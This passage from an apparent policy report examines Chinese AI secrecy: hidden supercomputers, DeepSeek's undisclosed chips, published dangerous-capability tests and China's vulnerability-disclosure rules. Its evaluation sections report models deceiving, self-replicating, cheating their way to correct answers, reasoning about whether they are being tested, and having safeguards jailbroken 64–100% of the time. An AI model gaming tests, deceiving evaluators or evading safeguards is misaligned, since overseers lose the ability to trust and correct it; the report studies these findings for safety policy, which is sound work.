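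Murphy accepts that working with the Seven Sons carries a higher risk but argues against a complete ban, and would judge each case by the project, the people and the field. McFaul and colleagues warn that blanket restrictions could disrupt useful research. Both are writing about joint research, where partners may share data and code for years. The case against a ban seems stronger for a two-day dialogue, where hosts can decide beforehand what to reveal.

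Excluding people by university would also be a poor filter. A ban on every university with secrecy credentials would shut out Peking University and more than a hundred others, along with many scientists who have never worked on a defence project. Limiting the ban to the best-known defence universities would miss a lot of military work. In McFaul and colleagues' data, 51 universities won at least two contracts. The Australian tracker rated 14 of these medium or low risk and did not list another eight. East China Normal University, which the tracker rated low risk, won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles perceive their surroundings.

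## Chinese computing power: the TOP500 list and DeepSeek's chips

Computing power should be one of the easier subjects for a safety dialogue, because it can be described by the number and type of chips and how long they run. Chinese institutions used to publish such figures readily, but they have become more guarded as the United States has tightened its controls on chip sales to China. Fear of those controls seems to explain the change better than Chinese secrecy law does. The evidence for this is fairly good for supercomputers and much weaker for AI companies.

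### How China left the list

The TOP500 is a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, published twice a year since 1993. Operators take part voluntarily by running a standard test called Linpack, in which the machine solves a huge set of equations, and sending the organisers the result. China first took the top spot in 2010. By November 2019, according to CDRinfo's *China Extends Lead in Number of TOP500 Supercomputers* (2019), China was extending its lead in the number of machines on the list, although the American machines had a higher combined speed.

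New Chinese machines then stopped appearing, though sources disagree about when. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (Balci, 2026) puts the last new submission in 2016, insideHPC (2025) dates the withdrawal to 2017, and The Express Tribune (2026) dates it to 2023. The 2016 and 2017 dates are hard to reconcile with China's growing lead in 2019. The 2023 date conflicts with the South China Morning Post's *China’s supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*, in which a Chinese scientist said in 2022 that submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of worsening relations with the United States. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* gives a date of about 2021, which fits best. By then the United States had restricted trade with Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, and with the centre in Wuxi that runs the Sunway machines.

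Machines already on the list stayed until faster ones pushed them off. Chik reported in *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500* that China still had more entries than any other country in 2022, but Balci counted only 40 Chinese machines shortly before the June 2026 edition.

### Hidden machines in public papers

The Chinese supercomputers missing from the TOP500 list were not very secret. Two of them, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, appeared in scientific papers entered for the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for supercomputing research. Tianhe-3 came from the National University of Defense Technology, the military academy. A third exascale machine, one that can do at least a billion billion calculations a second, had apparently come online later, when the United States had two, according to Tom's Hardware's *China May Have Unmatched Supercomputer Abilities, Third Exascale Machine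 Apparently Online*. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, found Chinese scientists "quite proud of the machines they have", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country*.

Outsiders knew that China's exascale supercomputers existed and roughly what they could do, but had no official Linpack scores to compare with American ones. insideHPC found that the machines were also missing from China's own list of its 100 fastest supercomputers.

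Chinese researchers told Dongarra that they weren't permitted to submit results, and the state centres may well have received a secrecy order. But the government probably wasn't trying to keep the machines themselves secret, since it let scientists use them to compete for an international prize. Asia Financial, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports Dongarra's explanation that Beijing feared even tougher American action if it boasted about its computers.

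Several outlets repeat Dongarra's account, so there are fewer independent sources than there appear to be, though the scientist who spoke to the South China Morning Post supports it independently. However, The Next Platform (2025) notes that a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois also stays off the list, so a machine's absence doesn't by itself show that anyone is hiding it from a foreign government.

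### Back in first place

In June 2026 a Chinese machine called LineShine entered the TOP500 list at number one. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives its speed as 2.198 exaflop/s, or about 2.2 billion billion calculations a second, which is more than 20% faster than the American machine El Capitan. No Chinese computer had led the ranking since 2017. LineShine was still first in November, and TOP500 noted that no other big Chinese system had appeared. Only 27 new machines from any country joined the November list, the fewest ever, so the absence of other new Chinese systems is weak evidence about Chinese policy.

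LineShine was fairly safe to disclose. Its processors, network and operating system are all Chinese, so Washington has few parts it could block, and its builders reportedly used no public money. Even so, the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen, which hosts the machine, has not said who designed the processor or which factory made it. Jon Peddie Research, an analyst firm, attributes the chip to Huawei. Withholding the names makes more sense if China wanted to protect suppliers from sanctions than if it wanted recognition for its chip design, as experts quoted in The Express Tribune suggested.

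The ranking is a poor guide to AI. Linpack needs very precise arithmetic, whereas AI training mostly uses faster, less precise arithmetic. On a TOP500 test that mixes the two, LineShine came fourth, with 7.92 exaflop/s against El Capitan's 16.7. The big cloud companies also don't submit most of their machines. The Express Tribune quotes Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California as saying that LineShine would not make the top five if they did. Participants in a dialogue would learn more about frontier AI from the companies that train the models.

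### What DeepSeek disclosed about V3 and R1

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund, used to be unusually open about its computing. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that the company trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American rules. The full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, nearly all of them in pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each chip, this would have cost $5.576 million.

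DeepSeek warned in the same report that the figure left out its earlier research and test runs, but many commentators still took DeepSeek as proof that AI developers don't need huge numbers of advanced chips. Gregory Allen repeated DeepSeek's warning in testimony to a US House committee and added that hundreds of experiments had come before the final run.

DeepSeek's figure for the final training run looks credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to estimate that a model like V3 should need about 2.5 million chip-hours, roughly a tenth less than DeepSeek reported. This check can't detect chips that DeepSeek owned and used for something else.

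In September 2025 the journal *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1, a model the company had built on V3 and trained to reason. According to the paper, training R1 cost $294,000 and used 512 H800 chips. CTV News reported that neither figure had been in the version released that January. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains that the $294,000 is in addition to the roughly $6 million spent on the underlying model. According to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*, the run lasted 80 hours. At $2 per chip-hour, using 512 chips for 80 hours would cost only about $82,000, so the published total must cover other stages of the work.

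DeepSeek also acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and had used them in early experiments. American officials had suspected it of holding H100s, which Nvidia may not sell to China. Nvidia confirmed that it had delivered the H800s before the United States restricted them, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. DeepSeek could therefore disclose the H800s without admitting to anything illegal. Review by a scientific journal may also have prompted the extra detail. If so, journals would be a useful source of disclosures that private talks don't produce.

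### The chips behind V4

DeepSeek released a preview of its next major model, V4, in April 2026. The accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), is as detailed about methods as the company's earlier papers. It describes the model's design, the amount of training text, the settings that controlled how fast the model learned, and two methods for recovering a training run that becomes unstable. But in the sections on infrastructure and training, DeepSeek doesn't state which chips it trained the model on, how many it used or for how long. The only clue is that it tested one piece of software on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

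Accounts from outside DeepSeek conflict on which chips it used. Tom's Hardware reported that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips. An unnamed Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had used Nvidia's most advanced chips, in breach of US export controls, but Reuters couldn't find out how the official knew.

Some of the confusion comes from the difference between training a model and running it for users. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek worked with Huawei so that V4 would run on Ascend chips, and that Huawei promised "full support". Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, notes that Reuters also reported some use of Ascend chips in training, but this could refer to the lighter work after pre-training. Cunningham finds no proof that Huawei chips were used for the pre-training.

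DeepSeek probably didn't do most of V4's training on Chinese chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company wanted to train on more Chinese chips and expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. V4 came out months before that. In an earlier attempt, DeepSeek couldn't complete a single training run on Huawei chips, according to TweakTown's *Huawei pressure blamed for DeepSeek's next-gen AI model delay*, which summarises the Financial Times.

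### How many chips does DeepSeek have?

In January 2025 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip supply chain and server spending, estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips. The estimate covered a whole generation of chips, from the H100 to the H20, a much weaker model for the Chinese market, so their total computing power could be much less than that of 50,000 H100s. "Access" may also include rented chips and chips that DeepSeek's parent company owned.

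A much lower figure emerged in July 2026, when someone leaked an account of a meeting between Liang and investors. Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that, according to the minutes, DeepSeek had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. Cunningham's version mentions about 16,000 Huawei chips, which Liang considered equal to 4,000 of Nvidia's newer B-series. It is unclear whether the 20,000 figure includes them. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the leak, and Liang, who was raising money for more chips, had a reason to stress how few the company had.

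The published facts about V4 allow a rough check. Engineers estimate the number of calculations in a training run by multiplying the number of parameters a model uses at each step by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it learns from, and then by six. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time. V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. V4's largest version uses 49 billion parameters and learned from 33 trillion tokens, which gives 9.7 × 10²⁴, about three times as many.

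At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, 10,000 H800s could have done this in 33 days. If the leak is genuine and most of the chips arrived after V4's release, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 of its own when it trained the model. That would have been enough, but so would 50,000, so a finished model is evidence only of the minimum number of chips its developer must have had.

### Why a company would hide them

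Ordinary trade secrecy explains DeepSeek's silence poorly. The company published V4's trained parameters and much of its training method, which should be more useful to a competitor than a chip count. It may still want to keep the count from suppliers, or from rivals bidding for the same hardware. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by the leak.

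State secrecy fits DeepSeek's case even less well, judging by what is public. Nobody has reported that officials classified the company's hardware. If the leaked account is genuine, Liang discussed it with a group of investors for about four hours, which would have been reckless if he believed the numbers were state secrets. This reasoning doesn't extend to the total for the whole country, because Chinese law treats combined data more strictly than a single company's figures.

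DeepSeek would have an obvious reason to hide its chip purchases if they broke American export controls. It has faced several investigations into whether it obtained restricted Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that DeepSeek's success partly reflects earlier failures in how Washington applied the controls, and treats large-scale smuggling as one of the two main threats to them. If DeepSeek had smuggled chips, an honest list could expose the middlemen and stop future deliveries. DeepSeek named its chips while they were legal to buy and stopped after the investigations began. This is consistent with hiding illegal purchases, but a company that had done nothing wrong might also stop, to avoid more questions.

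Beijing also gives DeepSeek a reason to stay silent about its chips. The Financial Times's three unnamed sources said that the government had pressed the company to use Huawei chips. Announcing that V4 had been trained on Nvidia chips would have been embarrassing, especially because DeepSeek's investors include some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

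If DeepSeek had trained its model on Huawei chips, it would have had good reason to announce it. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, announced in June 2026 that it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. It didn't name the chip but said that each had less memory than an H800. Cunningham therefore rules out Huawei's newer chips and suggests that Meituan used the older Ascend 910B or something similar.

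DeepSeek's silence about V4 therefore most likely hides its use of Nvidia chips, but the evidence isn't enough to tell whether the company fears Washington, Beijing or both. There is much stronger evidence that fear of Washington explains the secrecy about supercomputers. The distinction matters to organisers of dialogues because a Chinese engineer who fears sanctions would need to know that their answers won't reach the US Commerce Department, and no organiser of private talks can guarantee that.

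### National totals

Estimates for the whole country are rougher still. China's industry ministry put the country's AI computing capacity at 788 exaflop/s in mid-2025. That equals about 800,000 H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, a common standard for comparing chips, but only about 400,000 if it refers to the less precise 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek uses. The figure is also the theoretical capacity of the installed chips, whether or not they are in use.

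The main outside estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Its 2025 study of AI supercomputers found about 75% of their computing power in the United States and 15% in China. But the study covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity, and its figure for China could be much too low if Chinese owners hide more of their machines than others do.

Estimates of China's computing power can have large errors, because even the number of Nvidia H20 chips in the country is uncertain. Geopolitechs' *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift* found that most people in the industry guessed that China had 300,000 to 400,000 H20s, while some guessed as many as a million. An H20 does about 148 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, so the country's H20s could supply between 44 and 148 exaflop/s. Nvidia sold these chips legally, so estimates of smuggled chips must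 be even less accurate.

A national total is also a poor guide to the largest model a country could train. Cunningham estimates that Cambricon, one of Huawei's smaller Chinese competitors, shipped 142,000 AI chips in 2025. But chips from different makers use different software and connections, and there is little public evidence that anyone has trained one model across several brands. Negotiators who want to limit training need to know the size of the biggest cluster of matching chips.

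### From chips to the largest possible run

The size of a training run is the number of chips, times the useful calculations each chip does per second, times the number of seconds. In DeepSeek's figures for V3, 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations took 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per chip per second. A 90-day run lasts about 7.8 million seconds.

The first three rows of the table use that speed. The last two scale up Cunningham's estimates of how long 50,000 newer chips would take to train Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The table's benchmark is 10²⁶ calculations, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report their training runs.

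| Chips | Largest run in 90 days | Compared with 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 H800s, the cluster DeepSeek disclosed for V3 | 5.5 × 10²⁴ | About a twentieth |
| 20,000 H800s or equivalent, as in the leaked minutes | 5.3 × 10²⁵ | About half |
| 50,000 H800s or equivalent, a high reading of the SemiAnalysis estimate | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | Above |
| 50,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | Less than half |
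| 50,000 Nvidia GB300s | 4.3 × 10²⁶ | More than four times |

A company would need about 37,500 H800s to reach the threshold in 90 days. An American negotiator who knew only that DeepSeek had between 20,000 and 50,000 couldn't tell whether it could do so. A company with only 20,000 chips could still reach the threshold, but it would take 169 days.

An exact count of chips wouldn't be enough to determine the amount of computing without knowing their type, because the last two rows have the same number of chips and differ by a factor of ten. Cunningham's central estimate for training K3 on the Huawei chips is 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending on how efficiently the chips work and how often they fail. That range alone spreads the fourth row from 1.5 × 10²⁵ to 6.5 × 10²⁵. Engineers have proposed ways to check a training run without revealing all these details, but the two governments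 would first have to agree on what counts as part of the run. The final run may use a fifth or less of the computing that goes into developing a model. DeepSeek also combined more than ten specialist models to make V4, and the estimate for V4 doesn't include that step.

Some leading Chinese models were trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. V4 and LongCat each took about a tenth of that to pre-train. Cunningham estimates that K3 took roughly a quarter, assuming Moonshot used as much text as Meituan did for LongCat. An agreement with the American threshold would not have covered any of the three, even if every company had reported honestly. Negotiators could lower the threshold to 10²⁵, but a developer could then break the agreement with a much smaller hidden cluster. About 3,750 H800s, less than twice as many as DeepSeek disclosed in 2024, could do a run of that size in 90 days.

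## What Chinese developers and institutes publish about dangerous capabilities

Chinese institutions publish a fair amount about the dangerous capabilities of Chinese AI models. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research centre, has tested models from Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot and others for skill at cyberattacks and a tendency to deceive people. It has published the results online in English, so secrecy law is unlikely to cover all such results. But most of this work concerns models that are already publicly available. Companies disclose less about their own tests, and little about unreleased models.

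### Tests by Chinese institutes

Shanghai AI Laboratory sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model needs stronger safeguards. Testers assign a model to a zone by considering where people will run it, who or what might trigger harm, and which of its abilities would make that harm possible.

The laboratory's first results, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covered seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception, self-replication, collusion, and AI research that runs without human control. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, crossed the yellow line for self-replication or deception.

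Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated this work in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, testing 13 newer models, eight of them Chinese, in five of these areas. For cyberattacks, they gave each model a computer with hacking tools in an isolated environment and asked it to break into servers and find a hidden piece of text. The models solved easy and medium tasks quickly but failed those that needed long planning, and they usually couldn't correct a first attempt that went wrong. A harder test used 32 simulated environments in which a model had to turn a weakness into a working attack on its own.

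Some other findings reflect poorly on developers everywhere. Flaws in 1–5% of the training data were enough to make a model dishonest about unrelated subjects. Agents could also develop unsafe behavior from their own memory and tools, and Liu and colleagues found that reminding agents about safety gave only superficial protection.

Chinese criminal law defines intelligence so broadly that a researcher might take a risk by privately telling a foreigner how well a Chinese model attacks computers. Yet a government-backed laboratory has published such results for named models. It may have cleared the report with officials first, which a company scientist at a workshop couldn't easily do. Classifying the scores would also have achieved little, since the models were available before the testing ended in January 2026 and anyone could measure them again.

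The 2026 update has no new tests on biological or chemical weapons, where published details are most likely to help a terrorist. Secrecy law may not be the reason, because testers in other countries also keep such material private.

Other Chinese bodies have published criticism of the country's models. According to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. The think tank also acknowledged that humans might lose control of very advanced AI, but gave this risk a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term.

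Concordia AI also runs a platform that monitors cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* explains that developers' assessments of their own models lack common standards and independent checks, and that one-off tests by outsiders don't show how risks change over time. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI also writes safety guidance with one of the Chinese developers, so it may not be fully independent when judging that company.

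### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, but it doesn't appear to test models. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) concluded from dozens of interviews that it is mainly a coalition that represents China abroad and advises the government. The association's experts include Fu Ying, who led the Chinese side of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. Its listed address is at Tsinghua University.

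Several of the association's members do run tests, including Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Some of these tests look for answers that would harm China's national image, and others check whether a model could help someone make a dangerous chemical. Singer and colleagues add that the quality and nature of this work are sometimes unclear. A foreign scientist with a technical question about a test would therefore do better to ask the institute that ran it than the association.

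The association is useful to Beijing because it gives foreign safety institutes someone to talk to without requiring the government to choose a single Chinese institute to supervise the industry, or to impose binding tests on companies it wants to grow. Its leaders credibly claim official support, but their exact relationship with the government is uncertain, so it is unclear how far they could promise that a company would share anything.

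One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, might make secrecy a more immediate problem. It belongs to the industry ministry and also offers testing services to the military industry, so its staff could attend a civilian safety meeting while their colleagues handle defence secrets.

### What companies disclose

Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, published much more about one model than about its predecessor two months earlier. When it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it reported no results on benchmarks for cyberattacks, safeguards, or resistance to attempts to take over an AI agent, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI is the AI testing centre of the US standards institute NIST, and NIST's newest publications call it CAISSI.

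In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 with its scores on two cyber benchmarks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known software flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 scored below both on the other benchmark, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack.

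*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company also withheld the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners examined the model. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as its reason for delaying an open release.

Z.ai disclosed more in August than in June, probably because it decided that disclosure had become worthwhile. No known relaxation of secrecy law explains the change. The company had trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws, so a high score promoted the model as well as warning of its risks. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai also opened a public ledger of 2,436 flaws that the model had found in 269 open-source projects. A company has less to gain from publishing how often users can get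 its model to help with an attack.

DeepSeek has been open about some weaknesses. In its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, it warned about jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. If a jailbreak works, a model that reasons better gives the attacker a more practical plan. Anyone who downloads the model can also weaken its safeguards by training it further. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide that Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, cites the jailbreak warning as an example of good documentation.

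Tse and colleagues recommend that before releasing a model's weights, a developer retrain the model as an attacker would and measure the worst it can then do. The developer should compare the result with what people can already do using other models and tools, because a model that adds nothing new adds little risk. It should also consider how well hospitals, software companies and others could withstand the harm. Developers can release a model in the green zone freely, but should stage or restrict the release of one in the yellow zone and keep one in the red zone in the laboratory.

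This advice is demanding, and Z.ai's name on it gives it more weight than it would have from a think tank alone, but it is guidance and doesn't include evaluation results. Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release and report that Z.ai finished its safety evaluations before publishing the weights, but not what those evaluations found. They also leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse.

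Chinese companies have to show some test results to the government. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion has had to assess the service's security and register it with the internet regulator. The regulator publishes the names of registered services but not the assessments. The assessments deal largely with what a chatbot tells its users, including banned political content, so they may contain less about biological weapons or AI escaping human control than foreign safety researchers hope.

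### What outsiders can test

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own servers, so it did not need Z.ai's permission to test it. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that its copy worked properly, then ran the tests for which Z.ai had reported no results.

ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version and the patch that fixed it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the possible milestones, compared with 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

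CAISI also sent the model 30 plainly malicious requests about cyberattacks, and it refused most of them, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused to build an attack in the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to test its safeguards, whose wording was not openly malicious. It answered sensitive biology questions, which CAISI keeps private, more often than the American models did but less often than the other Chinese models.

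The British and American governments jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published their findings on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model and a few days before it was due to release the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) asked K3 to attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models.

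Outside tests can also embarrass developers. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. NIST (2025) published these figures alongside a finding about Chinese Communist Party narratives.

GLM-5.3 received the most attention. Z.ai said it had added safeguards to reject malicious requests, but Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past them 64–100% of the time with simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, a competitor that restricts its own strongest cyber models and so has an interest in this conclusion. However, other organisations have also studied the model:

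- Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).
- The security firm Irregular saw it succeed at attacks with several stages, but also break instructions and cheat its way to correct answers, as described by Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.
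- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in October 2026 on how it reasons about its own training.

Small differences between scores on such tests mean little. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the joint one two weeks later. The results also describe the downloaded model, so Z.ai's online service, which may have extra filters, could behave differently. A determined attacker would remove the safeguards built into the weights, but CAISI didn't, so its figures for misuse are a minimum.

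### Comparison with Western system cards

Leading Western developers usually release each major model with a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, risks and tests. None of the Chinese documents described here covers as much, but several together cover many of the same subjects.

| Subject | Chinese companies | Chinese institutes | Western companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Z.ai reported no safeguard results for GLM-5.2 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI test for it | OpenAI and Anthropic usually report their own tests |
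| Cyberattacks | Z.ai reported nothing for GLM-5.2 and two scores for GLM-5.3 | The Shanghai laboratory tested 13 models | OpenAI and Anthropic usually report their own tests |
| Loss of control | DeepSeek has described how it limits cheating by agents in training | The Shanghai laboratory tests deception and self-replication | OpenAI had Apollo Research test GPT-5.6 Sol for scheming and sabotage |
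| Tests before release | Z.ai's partners had two weeks before the weights came out | The 2026 report covers only models already available | Apollo Research also saw versions of GPT-5.6 Sol from before its release |
| Outside testers | Security partners that Z.ai chose | The institutes are themselves outsiders | Apollo Research, and sometimes government institutes |
| Failures admitted | DeepSeek warned that jailbreaks could make R1 more useful to attackers | Some models reached the yellow zone | OpenAI described unwanted reasoning that it saw during training |

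Two differences matter most for dialogue. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its work on GPT-5.6 Sol as a comparison with earlier versions of the model. Such a comparison lets testers see whether a problem grew or shrank before public release. Z.ai's security partners also saw GLM-5.3 early, but the company chose them, and the model was already finished.

Developers also differ in what they admit about training. OpenAI has described models that, late in training, reasoned elaborately about whether they were in a test and what the test would reward. Sometimes they wrongly concluded that they should follow a dangerous instruction because obedience would score well. OpenAI could see this because it kept versions from the middle of training. A foreign scientist with the finished weights of a Chinese model can look for similar reasoning, but can't find out when it began or what the developer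 did about it.

Western disclosure also has gaps, and the difference between Chinese and Western companies looks smaller when independent reviewers assess both. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that Z.ai had joined Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in sharing more about how it assesses risk. But across the companies, the reviewers found that the tests covered too few dangers and had weak validity, and that external reviews were far from independent.

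### What open weights don't reveal

Published weights don't include the training data, and without the data and code nobody else can fully repeat the training. Only the company can report incidents such as a failed experiment, a stolen password or an agent breaking out of its test environment, because outsiders can't learn about them directly from the weights.

Outsiders also learn less about a model when the company hasn't published its weights. Alibaba's Qwen3-max and a ByteDance model in the Shanghai laboratory's 2026 report are proprietary, so testers have to use them through the companies' services. Even for Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, which made their estimate of its overall cyber ability less certain. Foreign governments can't test a model that a company uses only internally.

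Some problems are hard to detect even with access to a model's weights, such as a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Outsiders also can't work out from the weights how a company monitors the model on its own servers. Tse and colleagues want developers to disclose whether a safety monitor reads a model's whole chain of reasoning or only its final answer.

### Law, business, staff and demand

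Secrecy law is a poor explanation for missing test results on released models. Once a company publishes a model's weights, foreigners can run the tests themselves. *Will China crack down on open weight models*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that officials evidently considered the risk tolerable for Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4, which are all free to download. It would be odd for officials to allow a model's release but treat its public benchmark scores as a state secret.

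The law could well matter more for unreleased models, work with military or government customers, and internal incidents that involve important infrastructure. Outsiders can't see any of these, so they can't tell from the public record whether a company is silent because the law bans disclosure or because it prefers privacy.

As with DeepSeek's chips, ordinary commercial secrecy can't be the whole explanation. *GLM-5* (2026) describes the systems Zhipu built to train agents on long tasks without leaving expensive chips idle. A company that publishes this but not a safeguard test may be protecting its reputation more than its technology.

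Thin staffing is probably part of the reason companies don't publish test results. Z.ai earned only $105 million in 2025, and Concordia AI's newsletter reported ByteDance's new safety department only in October 2026. But a staff shortage better explains why a company doesn't run a test than why it doesn't publish the results. Z.ai evaluated GLM-5.3 before releasing the weights, so publishing a summary of the results would have taken little extra work.

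Weak demand seems to explain more of the gap. Singer and colleagues found that China's leaders cared most about innovation and growth, and that the association's international work had not yet led to rigorous safety evaluations of Chinese frontier models at home. Customers can also download a model without asking for a safety report. By contrast, under the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, developers of the riskiest open models are expected to evaluate them and report serious incidents. This might lead Chinese companies to test more, though the reports would go to regulators and not necessarily to the public.

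China's policy on open weights could still change. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter concluded that new Chinese export controls on AI did not mean the end of open-weight models. When such controls were still under discussion, contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* found it unclear whether they came from concern about safety or fear of losing technology. If Beijing restricted the release of China's best models, foreign institutes could no longer test them, and what Chinese developers chose to say about dangerous capabilities would matter much more.

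## The 2021 rules on reporting software vulnerabilities

Most of the Chinese rules that affect AI researchers are vague about what they forbid, but the rules on software vulnerabilities are fairly explicit. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker break into a program or device. Someone in China who finds a new one may tell the product's maker, even a foreign one, but may not tell any other foreigner until the flaw is public. This affects AI safety because laboratories test whether their models can find such flaws, and the models now find a great many.

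### What the rules require

The industry ministry, the internet regulator and the police ministry issued the provisions on vulnerabilities in network products in July 2021. The provisions, which cover both hardware and software, took effect that September. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) explains that a maker that learns of a flaw in its product must fix it promptly and report it to the industry ministry's platform within two days. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the report has to give the product's name, model and version, the technical nature of the flaw, and the harm it could do.

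People who look for flaws in other companies' products may not publish a flaw before the maker has dealt with it, unless the authorities agree. They also may not exaggerate the danger or hand out tools for attacks. Article 9 bans them from giving undisclosed details to "overseas organizations or individuals other than network product providers", as translated in The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*.

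The penalties are much lighter than those for leaking state secrets. A finder who breaks the rules first gets a warning and an order to comply. Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan follow only if the finder refuses or the consequences are severe, though officials can also suspend a business or revoke its licence.

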